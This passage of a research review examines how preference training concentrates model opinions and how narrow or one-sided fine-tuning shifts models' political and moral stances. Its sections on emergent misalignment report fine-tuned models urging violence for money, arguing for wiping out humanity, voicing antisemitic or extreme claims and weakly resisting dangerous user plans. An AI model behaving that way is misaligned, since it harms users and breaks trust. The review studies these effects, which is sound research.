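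Their remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. When the bonus has a weight of exactly 1, an 80-20 split among raters becomes an 80-20 split in the model's answers. They proved that only this form makes the two splits match, apart from added terms that don't change the result.

Applied directly, the method made OPT-1.3B write gibberish. Its text had a perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, so a bonus for spreading probability shifts some of it onto them. The researchers therefore limited the bonus to text that was reasonably probable under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

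This version did match the reward model better. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, it lowered the score from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining mismatch is large, since a model that always gave an answer to which the reward model assigned a 21% share would also score about 1.57. The two comparisons also come from different settings of β, and at β = 0.1 the best improvement for Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. By the researchers' own entropy measure, the new Llama model was less varied than the ordinary one (0.79 against 1.05), and its answers were more than twice as long. The experiment supports the claim that the method reduces mismatch with a reward model, but it does not show that users would meet a wider range of opinions.

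### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues kept the reference model but limited its influence. They observed that the KL penalty does two jobs with one weight. It rewards the model for spreading its probability (entropy), and it charges the model for answers that are improbable under the reference model (cross-entropy). Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives each job its own weight. Training maximises

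expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

and the best achievable model then has

trained odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF or DPO. Setting α to 1 keeps the raters' odds at their original size, and a small β limits the reference model's influence. In the example of the grieving user, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 gives a religious reply 74% of the time, close to the 80% of raters who want one. Pure preference matching sets α to 1 and β to 0.

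A test on ordinary conversation used a version of Mistral-7B trained on the HH dataset and collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. It compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at higher temperatures, the usual way to get more variety. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. On six of them, it also beat more refined ways of sampling from the DPO model. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept using the same name and the same family relationship. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of nonsense, while the stories from the new method stayed mostly readable.

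Variety helped on hard mathematics problems when the model could make many attempts. Given 128 tries at the hardest questions in a set of school problems, a model trained with the new method solved 58%, compared with 49% for plain DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. It did worse on a single try at easy problems, solving 24% compared with 34%. It was less overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

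The political test comes closest to testing values. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass, an online quiz, and another model rated how much each response agreed with the statement. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stances than DPO, and more coherent text than DPO at high temperature. But the researchers measured only the spread of the stances and didn't compare it with any population's opinions, so a model that took sides at random would also have scored well.

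Some of the settings they used are also far from proportional. Their sample stories come from a model with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, which still turns an 80-20 split into 99.9% for the majority. They tried values of α up to 1.1, but in these models quality fell as α rose, so the best results lay between ordinary training and proportional representation.

### Whether the penalty is to blame

Both teams attribute the collapse to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it instead to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes. On concentration, the formula supports this second account, because weakening the penalty (lowering β) makes the majority more dominant, and removing it makes that dominance complete. The penalty is at fault in a narrower sense, because developers cannot raise it to protect minorities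 without also keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same dilemma in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, where a high β keeps the model close to the original, which suits people less well.

A similar trade-off appears in tasks that don't involve values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety kept falling in training without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid, and predicts that a model trained with a small β will still concentrate on a few valid answers if it cannot represent the ideal spread exactly.

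Lanchantin and colleagues found the same narrowing in a task with no majority view to amplify. When asked to invent a random person, Llama-3.1-8B used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DPO reduced variety, and the loss was greater when the model kept training on its own fresh answers. The researchers kept the training formula but changed the example answers, so that training favoured good, rare answers over poor, common ones. In the invented-person task, this produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO with fresh answers.

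### Reward learning as a Borda count

All of this assumes that the reward model accurately reproduces the raters' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the model's scores mean when raters disagree because of *hidden context*, which is anything affecting their choices that the data do not record, such as income or religion. They proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard reward learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

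A Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. The researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. To use invented numbers, suppose that including the information makes the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. On average, including it is worth 3.2 units per user. Because reward learning ignores the strength of the minority's need, the reward model still favours leaving the information out by 4 to 1, and preference training at β = 0.1 then removes it from almost all answers.

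The result can also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of users prefer a secular reply to a mixed one, and a mixed one to a sermon. The other 40% like the mixed reply best, then the sermon, then the secular reply. The secular reply wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but the mixed reply wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the sermon. With even reference odds and β = 0.1, the trained model would give the mixed reply roughly 95% of the time, although 60% of users prefer the secular one. If the developer removed the sermon, which is nobody's first choice, the model would instead give the secular reply 98% of the time.

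No better way of processing the same data can fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover each answer's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of alignment as a problem of collective choice, notes that most of the methods it covers take only pairwise comparisons as input. Discounting strong feelings also has advantages, since a system that gave them full weight might cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences. But a Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their choices to influence the model.

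Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range would be a sign to the developer that raters may be applying different standards. They tested this on HH, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. By their measure, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method detected the conflict without labels for which standard each rater had used.

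### Disagreement that should disappear

Near unanimity is sometimes what a developer wants. If 80 of 100 raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine and 20 make a mistake, the model should not recommend the wrong dose a fifth of the time. Amplifying the majority filters out individual errors, as a vote would.

Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH and acknowledge that much of it is thought to be random noise, which could explain why quality fell when they preserved more of the variation. If every comparison were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of about 75-25. Training at β = 0.1 would raise the majority's share to 99.999%, whether the minority chose differently through carelessness or because of their religious beliefs.

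Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward learning still ranks answers by their average benefit when errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Disagreements about values seldom meet these conditions, because each person tends to prefer the same kinds of answer each time. Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the raters' split only where there is no single correct answer. Somebody has to decide which questions those are, and they can't do it from the comparison results alone.

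### How much of this happens in real training

The formula describes the best achievable model, but real training may stop well before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, although the training target remains biased. Amplification also requires some variety in the reference model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with their users, finds that the effect almost vanishes when the reference model already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time.

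The most direct evidence on values comes from Bhatia and colleagues, whose models acquired most of their stances from example answers before preference training began. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The stances learned at this stage become the reference odds in the formula.

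Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference-training methods, using the popular datasets UltraFeedback and HH. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO with UltraFeedback shifted the probability of any stance by at most 0.13. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised it by 0.27. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is fair for DPO but understates the effects of PPO and SimPO.

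They attribute the small shifts to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in style or tone. The formula would predict small shifts in this case, because if neither stance wins more often than the other, the raters' odds are even, and even odds stay even when raised to any power. Ordinary preference data may therefore leave political stances unchanged while strongly amplifying whatever the raters consistently chose, such as a particular tone.

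The formula is harder to reconcile with their experiment on opposed answers, in which PPO barely moved the model and DPO only partly overcame an existing lean. Every label favoured the same side, so at the optimum the model would always take that side. With DPO, a smaller β produced less change, the reverse of what the formula gives at the optimum. These runs probably stopped far short of it. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its limit on movement only at the optimum, so β is a poor guide to where a model will be partway through training. The 99.9999% figure is best read as the direction in which training pushes, and as a forecast only for training that runs long enough on answers that really differ.

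### One-sided training on newer models

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked that push during training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options reflecting opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on one-sided answers, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

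With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the favoured side when answering neutrally worded questions. Under fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all the test questions early in the first pass through the data, even where they had originally leaned the other way. Because all the training examples took that side, a fine-tuned model that always takes it is reproducing them accurately.

Before training, the models could usually argue either side when instructed to. As training went on, they became worse at following a request for the opposing view, although the examples did not require them to lose this ability. A weaker KL penalty made the decline greater with both DPO and RLHF. By the end of fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 failed almost every test of whether it could match answers to both viewpoints. The decline came later when the models wrote free text instead of picking an option.

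The researchers reversed the loss in the Llama models with a little extra training in recognising which answer fitted which viewpoint. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default view. The recognition questions closely resembled the instructions in the main test, which may account for some of the recovery. Even so, a model that gives one view by default may be able to express another when a user asks, and developers can train these two behaviours separately.

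Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the default. The developer chooses a target mix of viewpoints, and training penalises the model for departing from it, in addition to the usual KL penalty. Within each viewpoint, the model still favours the answers with the highest reward. If the reference odds and the target are both even and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, a target penalty with a weight of 0.9 would keep an 80-20 split at 80-20. In the practical version, one model judges which prompts raise the value in question, and another rates the stance of each answer.

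In two preliminary tests on a Llama model, this method moved the mix of stances on one value closer to its target, while ordinary reward training pushed stances on another value to one side. The method pools ratings across all the relevant prompts because estimating the mix for each prompt would take many more answers. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on work and the other on family, and a user who asked only about work would see only one side.

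## How one-sided fine-tuning spreads to other subjects and towards the extremes

The formula for preference training covers the kinds of answer that raters compared, but fine-tuning on one-sided examples can also change a model's answers on subjects the examples never mention. Several teams have measured this by training copies of one model on opposing answers to the same questions. Their experiments are the most direct tests so far of whether uniform data polarise a model, although none includes the comparison needed to settle the question.

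### From one political subject to another

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) reported the effect in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six subjects in American politics, including immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 answers that all took the same side on one subject, leaving out any question that touched on the other five, and then tested it on all six.

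On most subjects, both models moved in the direction of their training. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. As few as 100 examples produced a shift, and so did a training set in which only 2% of the examples were political.

GPT-4 marked each answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and the researchers averaged these marks to score the models. An average of 1 means that every answer leaned right, however mildly. The study is therefore good evidence of a lean on subjects outside the training data, but it can't show whether individual answers became more extreme.

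Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how this spread happens inside four small open models. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of each and compared the activity of individual neurons, the network's basic units. About 4% of the neurons differed between the two copies regardless of which of six subjects the researchers trained them on. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original generally moved its answers to the right. Freezing the same neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects by 20% on average, which suggests that most of the spread does not depend on them.

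### Two hundred economics answers

Chen and colleagues used openly partisan answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether drier material has the same effect, and called the result *ideological generalisation*. They prepared 200 technical questions about economics, such as what a government should tax. A Claude model answered each question three times, once in line with right-leaning economics, once in line with left-leaning economics, and once as a balanced textbook would. The instructions required the same academic prose for all three and banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war subjects. All three sets of answers passed OpenAI's moderation check, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each.

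The researchers proposed two measures. *Breadth* is the range of subjects absent from the training data on which a model's answers shift significantly. To measure the shift, they had GPT-4.1 rate the lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), then subtracted the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's. *Amplification* is how far this shift exceeds the shift produced by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt.

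The average shift on other subjects was −0.186 for the right-leaning set and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. Across ten subjects with some ideological content, such as criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning, the average shift was about 0.20 in each direction and significant on all ten. The shifts on new economics questions were about 0.25, so most of the change carried over to subjects that the training examples did not cover. Shifts were smaller on everyday subjects such as food and holidays. Answers to questions chosen to have no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, shifted by 0.05 at most.

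Some of the spread looks like word association. When asked to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the right-trained model chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-trained model. Choices between east and west did not change. But word association would not explain why training a model on tax policy changed the opinions it gave on medicine. In American writing, particular opinions on tax, policing and the environment tend to appear together, and a model that has learned these patterns can presumably infer the other opinions from one of them.

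Musical taste seems to belong to the same packages. The researchers trained two more models on answers to 100 short questions about music, one on answers favouring country and the other on answers favouring hip-hop, pop and indie. Across the ten subjects, the country model moved 0.22 to the right and the other 0.15 to the left. To check that the link between music and politics wasn't just their own stereotype, the researchers had six models from different companies label the answers and other test material without seeing the intended labels. Their labels matched the intended ones 92% of the time, so the association is at least widespread among language models.

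Two further experiments used material that a company might choose for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions moved it to the left by 0.152; the answers treated individual complaints as signs of systemic inequality. Fine-tuning it on practical business advice for 62 finance questions moved it by −0.135 or +0.131, depending on the school of economics behind the answers.

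The effect also appeared with text written by people. Question-and-answer pages from conservative and libertarian think tanks moved the model by −0.07, and pages from progressive ones moved it by +0.11. These pages were openly political, and the progressive set covered guns and immigration as well as wages, so they are a weaker test than the economics answers of whether the effect spreads to other subjects.

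### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

On economics itself, five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved them by +0.17, compared with +0.24.

On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the average by about +0.15, three-quarters of the effect of training. Right-leaning examples moved it by only about −0.01, compared with −0.20 for training, and on criminal justice they moved answers to the left. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an easy way to preview which way fine-tuning will push a model. Their results support this advice for the left-leaning economics set, but previewing the right-leaning set would have given a developer almost no warning.

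The measure also compares five examples with 200, so part of the gap may come from the number of examples rather than the method. It also compares a trained model with a prompted one, so a large value does not mean that the trained model went beyond the people or texts it learned from. For example, a right-leaning economist might well hold firmer views on policing than the right-trained model.

### Towards the middle or away from it

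Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 leaned slightly left, with an average score of 0.58 across the ten subjects. Training it on right-leaning data shifted the average by −0.20, to about 0.38, and training it on left-leaning data shifted it equally far the other way, to about 0.78. The left-trained model therefore ended up far more one-sided, at 0.28 from the midpoint compared with 0.12 for the right-trained model.

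Tests without an AI judge show the same asymmetry. In 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning one 70% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics lowered this to 42%, which is closer to an even split, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 86%.

The shift was small on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the original model's answers were 0.047 closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. This gap narrowed to 0.008 after right-leaning training and widened to 0.072 after left-leaning training. Similarity to the American public as a whole rose from 0.688 to 0.708 after right-leaning training and fell to 0.669 after left-leaning training. By this measure, training on uniformly right-leaning answers made the model slightly more representative,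 because it offset the model's existing lean towards Democrats.

The effect was also weaker in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The right-leaning economics set moved it by −0.039 and the left-leaning set by +0.087. More intensive training increased both shifts, so the training settings may explain some of the difference between the two models.

### Extreme answers, and the trouble with the balanced set

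Graham and colleagues used separate tests to measure how extreme the replies were. They wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 for extreme left-wing ones. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training set | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.31 |
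| Balanced economics, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic prose | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot prose | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, chatbot prose | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, chatbot prose | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Country-music taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hip-hop, pop and indie taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Some replies were extreme. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave genetic explanations for differences between racial groups, the one trained on left-leaning economics defended revolutionary violence, and the country-music model produced antisemitic claims. None of these views appeared in the models' training data. Training on the think-tank pages also produced extreme replies. The share scoring 0.7 or more rose from 0.4% for the original model to 24.7% after training on the conservative and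 libertarian pages and 5.1% after training on the progressive ones.

The averages are harder to interpret. The judge was instructed to score a reply below 0.2 if it actively argues against an extreme premise, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it declines the premise with a brief explanation. A rise from 0.09 to 0.28 could therefore come from a few alarming replies, from generally weaker objections, or from both. The prompts were also leading, and ordinary users would seldom see such replies.

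All three models trained on academic economics became more extreme on both sets of prompts. The right-trained model scored slightly higher on left-wing prompts than on right-wing ones, which would be surprising if it had simply adopted a right-wing outlook. The balanced set raised right-wing extremity exactly as much as the right-leaning set did.

The researchers repeated the right-wing test with five replies per prompt instead of three. The original model scored 0.14, the left-trained model 0.12, the model trained on balanced answers 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40. The left-trained model no longer scored higher than the original, but the balanced model's score still rose more than half as much as the right-trained model's.

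Prose style seems to explain part of this. The researchers had a model rewrite the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone while keeping every argument. With the rewritten answers, the right-trained model was more extreme mainly on right-wing prompts, and the left-trained model only on left-wing ones. A model that has learned to answer everything like a professor may explain in detail any position it is asked about, whatever its own lean.

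A separate experiment on food safety also suggests that style matters. One training set gave accurate advice in scientific prose, and another gave the same advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The researchers then scored how firmly each model objected when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping insulin, with 1 meaning full resistance. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the model trained on scientific prose 0.82, and the one trained on wellness prose 0.58. A third model, trained on pseudoscience, scored 0.10. It also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so its general ability had declined, whereas every other model in the study stayed within one point of the original.

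The balanced economics set also moved the model's lean, from 0.58 to about 0.53. In Gemma-3, it produced a larger rightward shift (−0.060) than the right-leaning set did. The balanced set moved GPT-4.1 from −8.4 to −3.5 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, while the right-leaning set moved it only to −4.0. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications for a model like GPT-4.1. A simpler reading is that balanced answers taught a left-leaning model to be more balanced. Both readings would explain the change in lean, but not why the same model became more extreme when provoked.

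### Mixing in generic data

Graham and colleagues tested whether adding unrelated material could stop narrow training data from pushing a model in one direction. They mixed each one-sided economics set with an equal number of ordinary requests, such as coding and everyday questions, answered by the original GPT-4.1.

The remedy worked much better against right-leaning training than against left-leaning training. The average shift from right-leaning economics fell from −0.20 to −0.02, and the shift remained significant on only two of the ten subjects, environment and science. The average shift from left-leaning economics fell from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten. The researchers suggest that right-leaning training has to work against GPT-4.1's existing lean and so loses more of its effect when diluted. The generic answers may also have contributed, since GPT-4.1 wrote them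 and they could have reinforced its original tendencies.

On the repeated right-wing test, mixing lowered the right-trained model's extremity from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the original model's 0.14. The researchers add that mixing had essentially no effect on the left-trained model's extremity, but they measured this with right-wing prompts too, on which that model had been no more extreme than the original and so had no added extremity to reduce. They did not repeat the left-wing test, so the effect of mixing on left-wing extremity is unknown.

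Chen and colleagues had found that political examples could shift a model even when they made up only 2% of its training data, which suggests a much harder problem. Their examples were openly partisan and their models older, so the two results may not conflict. Neither study added material with opposing political views. Adding generic data broadens the subject matter and dilutes the one-sided examples, which is a different remedy from adding sources who disagree.

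### Emergent misalignment and personas

Related research uses training data that are harmful instead of merely one-sided. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment that began this research, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to make money through violence and arguments for wiping out humanity. Broad bad behaviour in a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

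A leading explanation concerns *personas*, the characters that a model can play. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Code with hidden flaws is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic author than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code moves the assistant towards the malicious character. The model then expresses that character's opinions on many subjects besides code.

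Researchers at OpenAI have found some direct evidence for this. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so.

Graham and colleagues think personas also explain some of their results. Their right-trained economics model engaged with racial theories when a prompt presented them academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories, as some professors might. A model trained to love classical music and look down on popular taste took right-leaning positions on some subjects and left-leaning ones on the environment. The pseudoscience model agreed with almost any challenge to mainstream opinion, from the left or the right. Each model seems to have acquired a recognisable character, and only some of these characters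 have a consistent place on the political spectrum.

Other explanations have not been ruled out. Fine-tuning may make a model forget part of its safety training. Harmful behaviours may also lie close together in the model's internal representations, so that training on one strengthens the others. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods, which makes it hard to test one against another.

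### Answers at the ends of the scale

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured extremity without provocative prompts. They asked models to answer a standard questionnaire of 30 moral statements as each of 100 invented people. For example, a model playing a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants rated from 0 to 5 whether children should learn respect for authority. Each model answered every statement ten times in every role, giving about 30,000 ratings.

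For GPT-4o, 19% of ratings were at either end of the scale (0 or 5). The share rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% in a control model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Random choice would give 33%, so noise alone would not explain the 73%.

Of the 54-point rise, 29 points also appeared in the control model, which was trained on harmless code, so only the remaining 25 can be attributed to the security flaws. Training GPT-4o on a narrow set of code evidently pushed its moral ratings towards the extremes, even when the code was harmless.

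In the same experiment with a personality questionnaire, only the insecure-code model gave extreme ratings more often than the original GPT-4o. It chose the ends of a 1 to 5 scale 60.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the original and 27.1% for the control model, which was trained on harmless code. How much fine-tuning itself contributes to extreme answers therefore depends on the questions.

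Costa and Vicente also tested GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. In all four models, training on insecure code shifted moral ratings towards both ends of the scale. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, it moved the ratings three to five times as far as training on secure code did. But one of the Qwen models became much less coherent after training on either kind of code, so GPT-4o is a better comparison.

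Differences between the personas' average ratings also grew, by 70% on average across the four models. This is closer to division than anything in the economics experiments, because the simulated people now disagree more sharply, but it does not show that they formed two camps. The personas were one-line descriptions not based on real people, so we can't tell from the study whether the old or the new answers were closer to how such people would reply.

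These models also became less consistent, unlike a person with strong convictions. When the insecure-code version of GPT-4o rated the same statement ten times in the same role, its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases. This happened twice with the control model and never with the original. The researchers ruled out failure to follow the rating instructions as the cause, because all three versions of GPT-4o answered every question correctly in a simple task with the same response format.

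Costa and Vicente doubt that a switch to a malicious character is the whole explanation. When they asked original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. But most of the models trained on insecure code rated care and fairness highly, along with almost everything else, when given no role to play. The researchers propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and they call this damage *persona-model collapse*. In one Qwen model, the internal states produced by 1,000 personas varied along fewer dimensions after insecure-code training, most clearly in the final layers. The difference was modest, and the comparison used only one training run for each type of code.

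Other harmful material had smaller effects. When the researchers trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, differences between personas grew by only 4–16%. Good medical advice reduced them by 2% in one model and 13% in the other. The researchers used gentler training settings in these runs, which may partly explain the smaller effects. Harmful material increased the differences in all these experiments, but the jump from 19% to 73% is not typical.

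### Uniform views, narrow subjects, harmful content or fine-tuning itself

Four features of the training could be responsible for these results. The examples express one viewpoint, they cover one subject, some of them are harmful, and any further training can disturb a finished model.

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more extreme simply by making it take sides more often. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on either liberal or conservative material and asked for its views on 105 political statements. The original model avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, the liberal version 0.42% and the conservative version 1.66%. For a small Llama model, the corresponding figures were 55%, 4% and 13%. A model that takes positions more often will give more partisan answers even if its underlying views are the same, and training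 on opinionated answers from mixed viewpoints might have the same effect.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model to name a favourite sports team, using about 100 examples for each. One set of examples named teams from the American South, and the other named teams from coastal states. He expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both models' answers to nine political questions differed from the original model's in similar ways, with no clear partisan pattern.

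The original Qwen model gave the same rating almost every time on most questions. The two fine-tuned models' ratings varied more, and each occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original almost always chose 9. When Terry asked them to explain such ratings, many replies were incoherent or contradicted the number. He suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions, or may only have become less coherent. A few extreme answers after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired an ideology.

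Harmful content contributes to emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, keeping the subject and training method the same. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the controls stayed near zero. The models' average scores after harmful training ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for a Mistral model.

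The two most recent models in that study were the least affected. This is only weak evidence that newer models resist the effect, because one of the two has an unusual design that may have limited what fine-tuning could change. Model size made no clear difference. The Mistral model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, which may explain some of its high score.

The effects of fine-tuning can spread to other subjects even without harmful content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to questions on a public chemistry forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones still caused some. Both sets were human answers to the same questions, so quality explains the difference between them, but something else must explain the misalignment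 caused by the upvoted answers. The economics answers were not harmful either, and they still shifted a model's views on many subjects.

Researchers have hardly tested the effect of narrow subject matter on its own. Every control set in these studies covers the same narrow subject as the set it is compared with, whether code, medicine or economics. Graham and colleagues mixed in generic data, which broadened the range of subjects but also halved the proportion of one-sided answers and doubled the size of the training set. A cleaner test would use 200 right-leaning answers spread across many subjects.

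The comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning economics is the best evidence on the effect of viewpoint. The two models were trained by the same method on answers to the same economics questions, written in the same academic prose, but they ended about 0.40 apart across ten other subjects. The viewpoint of the data therefore determined which way each model moved. But each set was uniform, as in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, so the effect of uniformity itself remains untested. The balanced set doesn't test it either, because its 200 answers all share an even-handed outlook.

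Graham and colleagues did not train a model on mixed views, with right-leaning answers to half of the economics questions and left-leaning answers to the other half. They have released their data, so another team could easily run this test. If the mixed model stayed close to the original model on the tests of extreme views, the uniformity of the training data would be the likely cause of the other models' more extreme answers. If it became as extreme as they did, the narrow subject, the academic prose or fine-tuning itself would be a better explanation. Researchers would also need economists of each school to answer the questions about policing and medicine, as a baseline.

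## Whether released models judge more extremely than people

Testing the claim would require comparing a released model with the people who rated its answers during training, but developers seldom publish who those raters were or what they believed. Researchers therefore compare the model with the public instead, asking both the same moral or political questions. Any gap could come from the raters, the pretraining text or the training method, but its shape still shows which of the four outcomes the model displays.

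### Opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option and compared it with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

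Santurkar and colleagues score similarity by how far answers would have to move along the scale to match, with 1 meaning identical. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pretraining, scored 0.774 against liberals and 0.773 against conservatives. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 and 0.683. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberals. The later model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it resembled both groups less than davinci did, probably because its answers were more concentrated. They implied an approval rating of over 99% for Joe Biden, and a model that always gives a group's most common answer will score poorly against any group whose members disagree among themselves.

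The score can't distinguish extreme answers from answers that are merely concentrated on one option. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first and last of four options. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.5, and so does a model that always picks the milder second option. The models' political lean also varied by topic, since even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

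### The Moral Machine

The best-known moral comparison uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave each of four models up to 50,000 similar scenarios and concluded that they might lean towards "more uncompromising decisions" than people.

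The study scores each of nine factors by how much it changes a character's chance of being spared. People scored 0.6 for species, so they saved the humans in about 80% of choices between humans and pets. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, so it saved the humans at least 95% of the time. If GPT-4's raters had split like the public, it would still have exaggerated their preference much less than the formula for preference training predicts at its usual settings.

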